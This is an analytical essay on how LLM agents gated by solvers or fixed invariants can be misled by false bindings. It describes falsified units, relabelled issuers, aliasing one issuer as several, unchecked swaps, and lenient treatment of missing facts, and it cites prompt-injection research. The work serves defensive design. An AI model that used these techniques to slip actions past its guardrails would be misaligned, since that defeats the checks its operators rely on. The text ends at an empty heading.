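# Evading formal invariants by manipulating variable bindings, units and entity mappings

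## How text becomes variables that a fixed limit can check

Companies increasingly let large language models use outside programs to place orders, move money and change bookings for them. A model can misread a document or be deceived, so engineers often put the most important limits outside the model. The model turns text into numbers and categories. An ordinary program, which the model cannot alter, compares these values with limits that people wrote in advance and stops any action that would break one.

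Such a limit is an *invariant*, a condition on variables that a system enforces at every step, whatever its goal. Examples are "exposure to issuer A stays at or below $5 million" and "no refund exceeds the price the customer paid".

The variables in an invariant exist only inside a program, where they stand for real things such as dollars, bonds and customers. A *binding* assigns a value, taken from the world or from text, to one of these variables. The *interpretation map* is the whole set of rules that turn real quantities and things into values of variables. A program can correctly compare 4,000,000 with a limit of 5,000,000 every time, but whether 4,000,000 is the amount the company really has at stake depends on the interpretation map. An attacker who cannot change the limit may still be able to change the map.

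### From a request to an action

When a user makes a request, the system first gathers supporting material such as invoices, price feeds and database records. A language model then extracts values for the invariant's variables from the request and this material, and these values become the bindings. A separate program checks the bound variables against the invariant. The system carries out the requested action if the check passes and refuses it if the check fails.

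Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of this that checks a chatbot's statements. Its documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee qualifies. Language models translate the exchange into three assignments: full-time status is true, tenure in months is 18, and eligibility is true. The company's policy says full-time staff with more than 12 months of service qualify, so the claim passes. AWS warns that the translation may contain errors because language models do it, but says the check that follows is mathematically sound if the translation is right. The translation depends heavily on the written description attached to each variable. If the description of the tenure variable leaves out the unit, the models may not convert an employee's "2 years"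 to 24.

This product does its checking with a *solver*, a program that finds values satisfying stated constraints or shows that none exist. Asked for a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5, a solver returns 4. If the number must also differ from 4, the solver reports that no solution exists. AWS uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false logic.

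Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, use an SMT solver to check an agent's actions before they run. They test this on an airline's customer-service agent, which can cancel or change bookings by calling tools (outside programs). People first translate the airline's policy into logical constraints with a model's help and review the result. Each tool also has a list of the variables that need values before a call to it can be checked. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the checker intercepts the call, and a language model fills in the listed variables from the conversation and the call's arguments. The solver then checks whether these values and the policy's constraints can all be satisfied together. If they can, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the checker blocks it and sends the agent the conflicting constraints,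 and the agent may revise its plan up to three times. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, likewise have a language model fill in the arguments of a policy that a program verifier has already checked.

Some variables in such a formula may receive no value. These are *free variables*, and the solver may choose values for them. Winston and colleagues' solver looks for any values of the free variables that make the call comply, so it can fill in a missing fact with whatever value lets the call through. Their list of required variables reduces the number of facts that can be filled in this way. AWS's product returns one result for a claim that the rules prove and a different result for a claim that could be true or false depending on conditions the text leaves out.

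### Optimisers and gates

Some systems use a solver to choose the action as well as to check it. An optimiser searches for the best values that the constraints permit. *SemOPT* (2026) gives the standard form of its problem:

$$\min_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le 0,\; h(x) = 0$$

Here $x$ stands for the quantities to choose, $f$ for the objective (a cost to minimise, or a profit with its sign reversed), $g$ for limits that $x$ may reach but not exceed, and $h$ for conditions that must hold exactly. *OPT-Engine* (2026) uses "auto-formulation" to mean translating a description in ordinary language into this form and then into code that a solver can run. The model has to identify the variables, the objective and the constraints that apply.

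*FinSkillBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for investment agents, includes 40 in which the agent must translate limits on single holdings, sectors and the number of holdings into an optimiser's settings. The agent scores zero on a task if it misreports which limits its portfolio meets, however good the portfolio is. In *OpenPM* (2026), a test system for portfolio-managing agents, a language model can set the limits themselves. An investor can either choose the word "conservative", which fixes a ceiling of 5% of the portfolio in any one name, or write a description such as "a cautious retiree", which the model turns into limits of the same type. If the model reports low confidence or the text contradicts itself, the system uses a "balanced" setting with a 10% ceiling. The limits are then fixed and the system enforces them. An outsider who could influence the investor's description would therefore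 be setting the limit, which is a different and worse problem than influencing the values that the system later compares with it.

A *gate* has a smaller job. It is a program outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) writes it as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

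The gate doesn't call a language model or change the database, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. Designers still have to decide what happens when the gate's code crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* lets the action go ahead, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, instead abandons the request if any step of the checking fails.

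An optimiser sets all the amounts together and will push them to a limit whenever that is most profitable. A gate only checks actions proposed to it, one at a time, so it can enforce a limit on a total only if its inputs include the total so far. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which deals with agents that trade on prediction markets, therefore checks every order against both a cap on the single trade and a cap on all open positions combined. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes the same split for trading agents in general, with checks on permitted instruments, order size and borrowing before an order goes out, and monitoring of the whole portfolio afterwards.

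Without a running total, decisions that are each correct can add up to a breach. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that tolerates $250,000 of unhedged exposure in a day and has fifty purchasing agents, each free to place orders of up to $50,000. A price alert makes buying sensible for all of them at once. Gates that check each order separately let the total exceed the company's limit by a factor of 2.4, while a single ledger shared by all fifty agents keeps it within the limit.

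### A treasury with one limit

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes corporate treasury work as a natural job for agents because they can pay suppliers, move idle balances and rebalance funds around the clock. But a manipulated or misconfigured agent can also move real assets quickly.

A company has $20 million in idle cash and lets a treasury agent invest it. The agent reads offers from banks, a report of current holdings, and a registry that lists each security's issuer, which is the company or government that borrowed money by selling it. The company's invariant caps exposure to issuer A at $5 million, where exposure means the amount the company would lose if A repaid nothing. The company starts with no securities issued by A.

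Suppose that securities from A pay 5% a year, that securities from a second issuer, B, pay 4%, and that no cap applies to B. Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the dollars placed with each. The optimiser's problem is then

$$\max\; 0.05\,x_A + 0.04\,x_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_A + x_B = 20{,}000{,}000,\;\; x_A \le 5{,}000{,}000,\;\; x_A, x_B \ge 0$$

The optimiser puts 5 million dollars in A, which is the cap, and 15 million in B, earning 850,000 dollars a year. Without the cap, it would put all 20 million in A and earn 1 million dollars a year. So the invariant costs the company 150,000 dollars a year in interest, and it is the only constraint that keeps the optimiser from putting more in A.

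With a gate, the agent proposes purchases one at a time. If the company already holds $3.5 million from A and the agent proposes $1 million more, the gate calculates a total of $4.5 million and allows the purchase. A second proposal of $1 million would bring the total to $5.5 million, so the gate blocks it.

The optimiser and the gate both use a dollar amount and a label naming the issuer, and the gate also uses a record of what the company already holds. All of these inputs come from documents and databases rather than from direct inspection of the bond.

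### What the attacker can reach

In the threat model that follows from this arrangement, an attacker can influence documents, tool results, labels or registry entries, but cannot edit the invariant, the solver or the gate.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, draws nearly the same line between what is trusted and what an attacker can influence. Its adversary controls or influences web pages, documents and tool outputs and needs no access to the model's internals. The paper treats the model as untrusted and trusts the policy and the program that permits or rejects actions. Girrens and Wang's adversary can also write misleading names and descriptions for tools, supply a tool that misbehaves, and plant material in database records that an honest tool later retrieves. They trust the user's request and the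 deployer's settings, including the link between each tool's name and the program that runs under it. A registry of issuers belongs with the material an attacker can influence if outsiders can submit entries, but with the trusted settings if the company fixed it at deployment and nobody else can write to it.

The best-known way to exploit this kind of access is *prompt injection*, which means planting text in material that a model reads in order to change what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's model then follows when it scores the candidates. This form is "indirect" because the applicant never has access to the recruiter's system. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases,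 but engineers can fix it by making the database always treat user input as data. A language model has no equivalent setting, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, with no built-in line between instructions and data. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem completely, and he advises designers to rely more on safeguards that contain no language model and that restrict what the system can do.

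Gates and solvers are safeguards of this sort, and they handle one kind of injection well. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) separates attacks that switch the agent's action from attacks that falsify a value. In its example of switching, a user asks for a transfer to savings, and planted text makes the agent pay a bill instead. A gate can catch this if its rules forbid the payment. In its example of falsifying, a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. The agent picks the right tool and colleague but sends the wrong amount because planted text misstated the total.

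An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. Girrens and Wang describe an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the agent carries out the intended steps, and the money goes to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges the same problem with its own proposals, since even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could pass bad data into a tool's arguments.

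### Four ways to change what a variable stands for

In this threat model, an attacker can change a unit, so that the number in the formula differs from the real quantity by some factor. They can change a label, so that a real thing drops out of the category the invariant limits. They can split one real resource across several variables, each of which stays under its own limit. They can also use an *unconstrained route*, which is an action that has the forbidden real effect but changes no variable in the invariant.

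In all four cases, the solver or gate computes correctly and the invariant is unchanged. This distinguishes them from some better-known failures, such as when an attacker rewrites the objective and so changes what the system tries to achieve. Invariants are designed to handle that kind of attack. If someone persuaded the treasury agent to buy as much of A as possible, the agent would become a worse investor, but with correct bindings the company would still end up with no more than $5 million in A.

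A different attack breaks the solver itself, so that it returns a wrong verdict on the formula it received. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a good remedy, in which the solver issues a certificate with each verdict and a second program checks it without trusting the solver. The certificate covers only the formula, so it remains valid even when the formula contains the wrong number. The paper assumes that the translation into logic is faithful and studies an attack at the end of the process, where planted text makes a model report the opposite of the verdict to a user. If a gate acts directly on the verdict, there is no such report for an attacker to corrupt.

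An invariant that was wrong from the start can also be mistaken for manipulation. Winston and colleagues found one when they translated the airline's policy. An automatic tool produced a rule that allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking but no rule that prohibited it later, so the solver let forbidden cancellations through. No attacker was involved, and accurate bindings would not have stopped those cancellations. A fair way to tell a faulty invariant from a manipulated unit or label is to ask whether accurate bindings would have stopped the action.

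The test works less well for unconstrained routes, where the fault could lie either in the invariant, for leaving something out, or in the interpretation map, for failing to count it. In a borderline example from AWS, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the product may declare the claim valid, though AWS expects it to list the fake note among the parts of the text it could not translate.

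## What a satisfied constraint proves about the world

A gate that lets the treasury agent buy a bond has established only that the values it received satisfy the invariant. Some notation helps state how good the interpretation map must be for the company's real losses to stay within the limit too.

### The soundness condition

Let $w$ be the state of the world that would follow if the system carried out a proposed action, including every bond, contract and debt, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The true interpretation map $m$ gives each variable the value it ought to have in $w$. The system uses its own map, $m'$, which consists of the documents, registries and language model it relies on. The invariant $I$ is a condition on variables, and the real requirement $R$ is a condition on the world. For the treasury, $I$ is "the exposure variable is at most 5,000,000" and $R$ is "the company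 would lose at most 5 million dollars if A repaid nothing".

A solver or gate that works correctly lets an action through only if $I(m'(w))$ is true. The action is safe only if $R(w)$ is true. To get from one to the other, the company needs a further premise, and needs it for every state that the agent could bring about:

$$I(m'(w)) \Rightarrow R(w)$$

This is the soundness condition. Two simpler claims are together enough to establish it:

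$$I(m(w)) \Rightarrow R(w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(m'(w)) \Rightarrow I(m(w))$$

A satisfied invariant shows that the world is in an acceptable state if two claims are true. The first is that the invariant would be good enough if every value it checked were accurate. This is false for the airline rule that never prohibited late cancellations. The second is that the system's values never pass a check that the true values would fail. An attacker can make this claim false by changing a unit or a label.

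A cap can still limit real exposure when the system's map has errors. An error that overstates exposure costs the company some interest but can't cause a breach. Errors that understate exposure are tolerable only if the company knows how large they can get. If recorded exposure is never less than half of real exposure, capping recorded exposure at 2.5 million keeps real exposure at or below 5 million. A false issuer label on one of A's bonds creates an error with no such bound, because the bond adds nothing to recorded exposure to A however much of it the company buys.

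A more powerful solver can't supply the missing premise. Suppose that in one world the company holds 200,000 dollars of A's debt and its records are correct. In another it holds 20 million dollars, but somebody has recorded the exposure at one hundredth of its value. The solver receives 200,000 in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both, and will either let a breach through or block a company that is well within its limit. The same problem arises whenever two states of the world produce the same values but only one of them meets the real requirement. A certificate doesn't help either, since it covers only the formula. Another fact about the world, such as a statement from the bank that holds the bonds, would help, but using it changes the system's interpretation map and doesn't require a new solver.

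AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the checks don't protect against prompt injection, because they validate exactly what the customer sends, manipulated or not. It advises adding a separate filter for injected text, but such a filter may miss a false value that comes with no instruction.

### An older account of the same gap

Software engineers described this problem long before language models existed. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which programmers build, from the environment, which is the part of the world where the customer wants something to happen. A requirement $R$ is a condition on the environment. A specification $S$ is a condition on the events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as the signal from a sensor. Environment assertions $E$ describe how the world behaves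 whatever the machine does. The engineer's job is to show that

$$E, S \vdash R$$

which means that $R$ follows by logic from $E$ and $S$ with no other knowledge of the environment. Jackson insists on an entailment here. Writing "$E$ and $S$ imply $R$" as one more statement about the world would just be assuming the thing that the engineer has to show.

His example is a lift. The program can't detect the lift car directly, but it can read a sensor that switches on when the car is between 8.25 inches below a floor and 0.25 inches above it. The car rises a further 8 inches after the motor stops. These two facts belong to $E$. If the program stops the motor when the sensor switches on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If somebody then moves the sensor down by a foot, the program still meets its specification, but the car halts a foot lower and passengers have to climb out.

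In the treasury, the specification forbids any purchase that would push the exposure variable above 5 million. The requirement concerns the company's real losses. The environment assertions include "the registry names the true issuer of every security" and "the holdings report is in dollars". An attacker who edits the registry makes the first assertion false, so the argument from specification to requirement no longer applies, even though each step is still valid.

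Jackson uses the term "designation" for the link between a formal term and the world, which pairs the term with a rule for recognising what it stands for. He argues that "flight" is a poor choice of basic term for an airline's software, because nobody can say for certain whether a cancelled flight is a flight or whether two planes can fly one flight. "Issuer" is similarly ambiguous when a company borrows through subsidiaries. Since recognition rules are always imperfect, Jackson concludes that a claim that a system meets its requirements can't be more accurate than the designations it relies on.

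He also distinguishes designated terms from terms defined by calculation. A warehouse's expected stock is the sum of all recorded deliveries minus all recorded withdrawals. Its actual stock is the number of items on the shelves. Anyone who says the two are equal is making a claim about the warehouse, that nobody steals anything and nothing evaporates. The treasury's exposure variable is like expected stock because the system computes it by adding up recorded purchases with A's name on them. A gate that treats this sum as the company's actual exposure relies on a similar unstated claim.

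The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows that a bad mapping can do harm without an attacker. The control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson counts this among the contributory causes of the accident, and thinks engineers made the mistake easily because nobody had written down what "valve shut" was supposed to mean.

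Sometimes the machine can't observe enough to enforce a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program could do this unless the customer changed the equipment.

Jackson developed this account with Pamela Zave, and their paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997) presents its mature form. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the entailment to undergraduates as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

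Huang and Deng start their model of how a language model and a solver work together with a similar premise. Their Assumption 1 is that the formula, and the rule for reading an answer off the verdict, are faithful to the question. Assumption 2 is that the solver decides every formula correctly. They prove from these two assumptions that the verdict gives the true answer. Certificates strongly support Assumption 2 but give no support to Assumption 1, so Huang and Deng recommend that human reviewers spend their time on the formula instead of rechecking the verdict.

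Huang and Deng call a formula faithful if it gets the same verdict as the intended formula would, so a formula with a wrong number is still faithful if the error doesn't change the verdict. The soundness condition is slightly weaker, because it also allows errors that block a legitimate action. Huang and Deng's experiments assume faithfulness, so the results can't show how often it holds in practice. They also found that planted text made five open models report the opposite of a correct verdict in 61% of trials without a defense.

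### Four ways to put 20 million dollars into A

The treasury shows how much a false map can cost. Raise A's return to 6% a year and leave B's at 4%. In millions of dollars, with $e_A$ for the recorded exposure to A, the optimiser's problem is

$$\max\; 0.06\,x_A + 0.04\,x_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_A + x_B = 20,\;\; e_A \le 5,\;\; x_A, x_B \ge 0$$

If the records are accurate, $e_A = x_A$. All the cash must go into A or B, so $x_B = 20 - x_A$ and the yearly return is $0.8 + 0.02\,x_A$. Each extra million in A adds 20,000 dollars to that return, so the optimiser puts as much into A as the constraints allow. With accurate records, the optimum is 5 in A and 15 in B, which returns 900,000 dollars a year.

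Each of the four changes below brings real exposure to 20 million, four times the limit, while the solver correctly finds that every constraint holds.

| Change | What the solver checks | Recorded exposure to A | Real exposure to A | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x_A \le 5$ | 5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Exposure recorded at one hundredth | $0.01\,x_A \le 5$ | 0.2 | 20 | 1.2 |
| A's securities labelled as B's | $0 \le 5$ | 0 | 20 | 1.2 |
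| A listed as four issuers | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4 \le 5$ | 5 under each name | 20 | 1.2 |
| A held partly through a swap | $x_A \le 5$ | 5 | 20 | 1.125 |

With the false unit, the cap on recorded exposure is equivalent to a real cap of 500 million, so only the cash balance still limits the purchase. An error of a factor of four would have been enough for the purchase to pass the cap. The larger error is also harder to notice, at least for a reviewer who looks for positions close to their limits, because recorded exposure is 4% of the cap.

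With the false label, the registry lists A's securities under B. The optimiser finds two securities listed under B, one paying 6% and the other 4%, and puts everything into the one paying 6%. The exposure variable for A stays at zero.

Listing A as four issuers allows a total position of 20 million if the system caps each name separately at 5 million. Three names would have allowed only 15 million. All four positions are exactly at their limits, which might make a careful reviewer suspicious. A single cap on their sum would have stopped the purchase.

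A swap is a contract to exchange payments. In this example the company hands cash to a bank, the bank pays it a return based on A's securities, and the company bears the loss if A fails to repay. The company never owns the securities, so a cap on securities held doesn't cover the swap. Suppose the bank keeps a fee and pays 5.5%. This is worse than buying A directly but better than buying B, so the optimiser puts 5 million into A's securities and 15 million into the swap.

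In all of these cases, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to buy A. Once the cap stops working, the optimiser moves money into A because A returns more. Economists call the extra 20,000 dollars per million the constraint's shadow price, meaning the gain from relaxing the limit slightly. If A paid less than B, the shadow price would be zero, and the same false unit would change nothing because the optimiser wouldn't buy any A anyway. The caps that matter most to an attacker who can only change bindings are therefore the ones that limit what the optimiser buys. With a gate, false inputs only remove a barrier, and some agent still has to propose the purchase.

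### Values that nobody supplied

So far every variable has had a value, true or false. A free variable has no value, and the result depends on which question the engineers ask the solver.

Suppose the gate must check $h + p \le 5$, where $h$ is what the company already holds from A and $p$ is the proposed purchase, both in millions. The agent proposes $p = 1$, but the holdings report is missing a line, so $h$ is free. If the gate checks whether *some* value of $h$ satisfies the limit, the solver finds $h = 0$ and the purchase goes ahead, even if the company really holds 4.5 million. If the gate checks whether *every* possible value of $h$ satisfies the limit, the check fails because $h$ might be 4.5, and the gate blocks the purchase.

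In general, write $b$ for the values the system has, $y$ for the missing facts, $K$ for what the system knows about them (for example, that holdings are never negative), and $P$ for the policy. The lenient reading allows an action if

$$\exists y\,\big(K(b,y) \wedge P(b,y)\big)$$

and the strict reading allows it if

$$\forall y\,\big(K(b,y) \Rightarrow P(b,y)\big)$$

A solver can test the strict reading by searching for a counterexample, a value of $y$ that is consistent with the facts the system has but makes the action violate the policy. If the solver proves that none exists, the action complies whatever the missing facts turn out to be. The two readings give the same result when every variable has a value.

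The lenient reading makes an attacker's work easier. To falsify a number, an attacker needs some knowledge of which number will pass. Under the lenient reading, the attacker can instead keep a value from reaching the system, and the solver will find one that passes. The airline checker of Winston and colleagues uses this reading.

AWS's product returns a separate result for each of the two readings. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, a reference page for developers, describes a "valid" result as one that leaves no possible alternative. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckSatisfiableFinding*, a "satisfiable" result can include one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. But the product only reports its findings, and the customer's application has to act on them. A developer who treats "satisfiable" as "permitted" has chosen the lenient reading, perhaps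 without realising it.

*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs and rejects the plan unless every possible way of carrying it out satisfies the policy. It relies on a contract for each tool, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. The proof therefore covers every result the contracts allow, but not cases where a tool returns something its contract rules out.

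Under the strict reading, if the system's facts contradict one another, the formula is true of any action, because no value of $y$ fits the facts and so there is no counterexample. An attacker who could plant a contradiction would get every action approved. Engineers can prevent this by first checking that the facts are consistent. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* lists a separate result, "impossible", for cases such as faulty premises, where the software can't determine anything about the claims. Soteria's verifier checks that the conditions it assumes at a step of the plan can all be true together.

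The larger drawback of strictness is that it blocks legitimate actions. If the known facts are consistent, every action that passes the strict test also passes the lenient one, so strictness can only add refusals. Suppose a policy depends on five facts, each missing from the conversation 5% of the time independently of the others, and any missing fact could change the verdict. A strict gate would then refuse $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, of requests that comply with the policy. Real agents can often ask the customer for a missing fact, so some of these refusals would be delays. But even Winston and colleagues' checker, which uses the lenient test, somewhat reduced the number of correct booking changes the agent made.

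Looking facts up can avoid much of this drawback. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent served simulated airline customers and a gate checked each change it proposed against the rules and the current database. The gate refused 33 calls in 24 conversations, including 14 cancellations of bookings that didn't qualify. The agent's success rate rose by 15 percentage points, and the share of conversations in which it made a wrongful change fell by 19. The agent received each refusal as an ordinary error message, so it could try something else. This is good evidence that blocking doesn't have to make an agent less useful when the facts are available and true. The test involved no attacker and the database was accurate, so it doesn't show what happens when the looked-up value is false.

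It would also be a mistake to forbid the solver from choosing anything. An optimiser's whole job is to choose $x_A$, and this is harmless because the company then buys the amount the solver chose. Current holdings are different, since a solver that picks $h = 0$ doesn't make the company's bonds disappear. *MENTOR* (2026), another system for checking tool calls, draws the line in this way. Its solver searches for acceptable values of a proposed call's arguments, such as which flight to book, but it first replaces every expression about past events with a fixed value. With $a$ for the choices that the system controls, a sensible test combines the two readings:

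$$\exists a\; \forall y\,\big(K(b,y) \Rightarrow P(a,b,y)\big)$$

The solver may pick any action it likes, as long as that action complies under every possible value of the facts it doesn't know.

### Whether a richer invariant would solve the problem

A natural reply is that the treasury's invariant was too simple, and that a better one would have held. This is right about the swap. Write $s$ for the amount in the swap and replace the cap with

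$$x_A + s \le 5$$

Adding the missing term closes this route, and the optimiser goes back to 5 million in A's securities, nothing in the swap and 15 million in B. But engineers have to think of each route in advance, and a bank can invent a new kind of contract after they have finished.

The same change doesn't address the other three. With the false unit, the solver checks $0.01\,(x_A + s) \le 5$ and 20 million dollars still passes. With the false label, A's securities still count towards B. With four names, each name gets its own improved cap. Adding more limits on the same variables can't help, because they would all use the same false values.

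Richer invariants also need more bindings. To fill in $s$, the system has to learn which issuer each swap refers to, probably from a contract that a language model reads. An attacker who could previously use swaps because the invariant didn't cover them may now try to get the wrong issuer's name into the record. If nobody supplies a value for $s$, the lenient reading lets the solver set it to zero, and the new term adds no protection.

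A better version of the reply adds a consistency check requiring that the company's recorded exposures to all issuers add up to the cash it has spent. This would catch the false unit, since recorded exposure would total 0.2 million against 20 million of spending. The check works because the bank balance is a separate record of spending that the attacker hasn't changed. It would miss the false label and the four names, because in those cases only the names are wrong and the records still add up to 20 million.

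Changing where the values come from deals with false bindings more directly, and the invariant can stay the same. *NOMOS* (Yu, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and what the user says, never from the model's own claims. A model that has been talked into believing that a customer qualifies for a refund can't pass this belief to the gate. But a registry entry that lists A's bonds as B's is a genuine tool result, so such a gate would accept it as a fact.

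## Which limits survive when one resource is split into several

When the treasury's registry listed issuer A under four names, every amount in the records was correct and every name stayed within its cap, so the only error was the number of names. If engineers can't stop an attacker from adding names, they can still ask whether a different kind of limit would have held.

### Charges and budgets

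Many limits have the same form. The system keeps a list of items, such as holdings, payments or accounts. An item of size $x$ uses up an amount $g(x)$ of a fixed budget $B$, and the system accepts the list only if

$$g(x_1) + g(x_2) + \dots + g(x_n) \le B$$

We call $g(x)$ the charge for an item of size $x$. If $g(x) = x$, the limit is a cap on the total. A cap of $c$ on each item can be written in the same form, with a charge of zero for sizes up to $c$ and a charge larger than $B$ for anything bigger. A limit on the number of items uses a charge of 1 for each item, whatever its size.

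Splitting replaces an item of size $x+y$ with two items of sizes $x$ and $y$, and merging does the reverse. Either move helps the attacker if it lowers the total charge, because there is then some budget that the list exceeds before the move but fits afterwards. The other items don't affect whether the move lowers the total, since their charges stay the same.

Splitting therefore never helps if, for all sizes,

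$$g(x+y) \le g(x) + g(y)$$

Mathematicians call such a charge subadditive. Splitting into more than two parts can't help either, because it is a series of splits into two. If the inequality is reversed, the charge is superadditive and merging never helps.

A cap of $c$ on each item is superadditive, so it resists merging but not splitting. An item of size $2c$ exceeds the cap but passes if split into two items of size $c$. An attacker can get an amount $X$ through with $X/c$ names, rounded up, so halving the cap at most doubles the number of names needed.

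Gentler charges can fail in the same way. Suppose a designer wants to discourage concentration and charges $x^2$, with $x$ in millions. Then 20 million under one name costs 400 units, and 5 million under each of four names costs 100. With $n$ equal parts the cost is $400/n$, which the attacker can make as small as they like. In general, the charge on $n$ equal parts of $X$ is

$$n\,g(X/n) = X \cdot \frac{g(X/n)}{X/n}$$

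so splitting defeats any charge whose cost per dollar falls to zero for very small items. A rule that ignores items below a minimum size always has this flaw, however strict it is about larger ones.

Subadditive charges can instead be evaded by merging items. An agent limited to three payments a day can merge ten invoices from one supplier into a single payment. If the company mainly wants to limit the total, it can charge every item at least its own size, for instance the size plus a fixed amount. The real total then can't exceed $B$ however the attacker divides it, although merging still reduces the total charge.

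### Why only a cap on the total resists both

If neither splitting nor merging ever helps, both inequalities hold, and so

$$g(x+y) = g(x) + g(y)$$

A charge with this property is additive. Under the mild assumption that a larger item is never charged less than a smaller one, the charge must also be a fixed rate per dollar. Since $q$ items of size $1/q$ make one item of size 1, each is charged $g(1)/q$, and $p$ of them are charged $(p/q)\,g(1)$. So $g(x) = kx$ for every fraction $x$, where $k = g(1)$. Any other size lies between two fractions as close together as we like, and its charge must lie between theirs, so the formula holds for every size. A limit on this charge is therefore a cap on the total, apart from the choice of unit.

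Nonlinear additive charges exist in mathematics, but they assign negative values to some items, so nobody would base a limit on one.

Rounding can make even a limit on the total vulnerable to splitting. A program that rounds each amount down to the nearest thousand dollars before adding counts any number of $999 payments as zero. Rounding each amount up is subadditive, so splitting a payment can't lower the total. If the program rounds only once, after adding, splitting doesn't change the total.

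### Sharing out a bankrupt firm

Economists reached the same conclusion from a different problem. When a bankrupt firm owes more than it has, someone must divide what is left among the creditors according to their claims. A creditor might register part of a claim under another name, or several creditors might pool theirs. The algebra is the same, except that the inequalities reverse because creditors want a larger award, whereas the attacker wanted a smaller charge.

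De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, shows that an apparently fair rule can reward creditors both for splitting claims and for merging them. When there is little money, the "Talmudic" rule divides gains as equally as possible, up to half of each claim. When there is more, it divides losses in a similar way. Suppose the claims are 100, 200, 300 and 400. With 400 to share out, the largest creditor gets 125, but would get 175 by presenting the claim as two claims of 200, which receive 87.5 each. With 700 to share out, the two smallest creditors get about 167 between them, but would get 200 by pooling their claims.

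The proportional rule, which pays every creditor the same fraction of their claim, is the only rule that resists both merging and splitting. O'Neill proved a version of this in 1982 under several extra conditions, including that creditors with equal claims get equal awards and that adding a creditor with a zero claim changes nothing. De Frutos removed these conditions. The remaining assumptions are that awards are never negative and add up to the money available, that claims total at least that amount, and that there is no upper limit on the number of potential creditors. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) weakens the assumptions again. It requires only three potential creditors, and the rule has to resist only merging by pairs and splitting into two. It also replaces the assumption of non-negative awards with a much weaker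 condition that keeps awards from varying without bound in both directions.

*Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) shows that most of the result holds even if only creditors with equal claims can merge and a creditor can split only into equal parts. Division must still be proportional when all claims are rational numbers, and for all claims if the rule is also continuous or never gives less for a larger claim. The proof above has the same two stages, first using equal parts and then squeezing between rational numbers.

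De Frutos points out that creditors often can't both split and pool their claims. A bank can split a claim by transferring part of it to subsidiaries, while people who own a firm's debts may be able to pool them but not divide them. A designer who is sure that creditors can make only one of these moves has many more rules to choose from.

Ju and colleagues also study the case where the set of names is fixed and creditors can only move claims among existing names. More rules are safe in that case, including equal division, which ignores the claims. Equal division stops being safe once somebody can add a name. Suppose the company with fifty purchasing agents divided its $250,000 tolerance into equal shares of $5,000. A department that registered its agent twice would get two shares out of 51, or about $9,800. Dividing the tolerance in proportion to each department's audited spending would give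 that department nothing extra, as long as registering a second agent didn't also duplicate the spending record.

Their theorem also covers items with several attributes, such as claims on several types of asset. A rule that resists the movement of claims can weight the attributes differently and change the weights when the overall totals change, but the weights can't depend on how those totals are divided between names. They add that no proportional rule is available if awards must be whole numbers, which is the rounding problem again.

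### A total with a name missing

A cap on the total works only if the system knows what to add up. Let $S$ be the full set of names that refer to issuer A, and let $L$ be those names in $S$ that the system has on its list. Then

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} x_i}_{\text{real exposure}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in L} x_i}_{\text{what the system caps}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S \setminus L} x_i}_{\text{what it misses}}$$

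The cap does not limit the last term. If the system gives each unrecognised name its own cap of 5 million, $k$ missing aliases can add as much as $5k$ million to real exposure. If it gives them no cap, one missing alias can expose the whole cash balance. The safest default is to count every unrecognised name towards A's cap until somebody shows otherwise, but this blocks many legitimate purchases.

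A cap of 5 million on the company's total lending to private borrowers would work without the list, however many names A had. But it wouldn't make the company spread its money, which is the purpose of a cap on A. If false names look like real issuers, lending 20 million to one issuer under four names produces the same records as lending 5 million to each of four real issuers, so every limit on concentration needs outside information about which names belong together.

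### Counting identities without an authority

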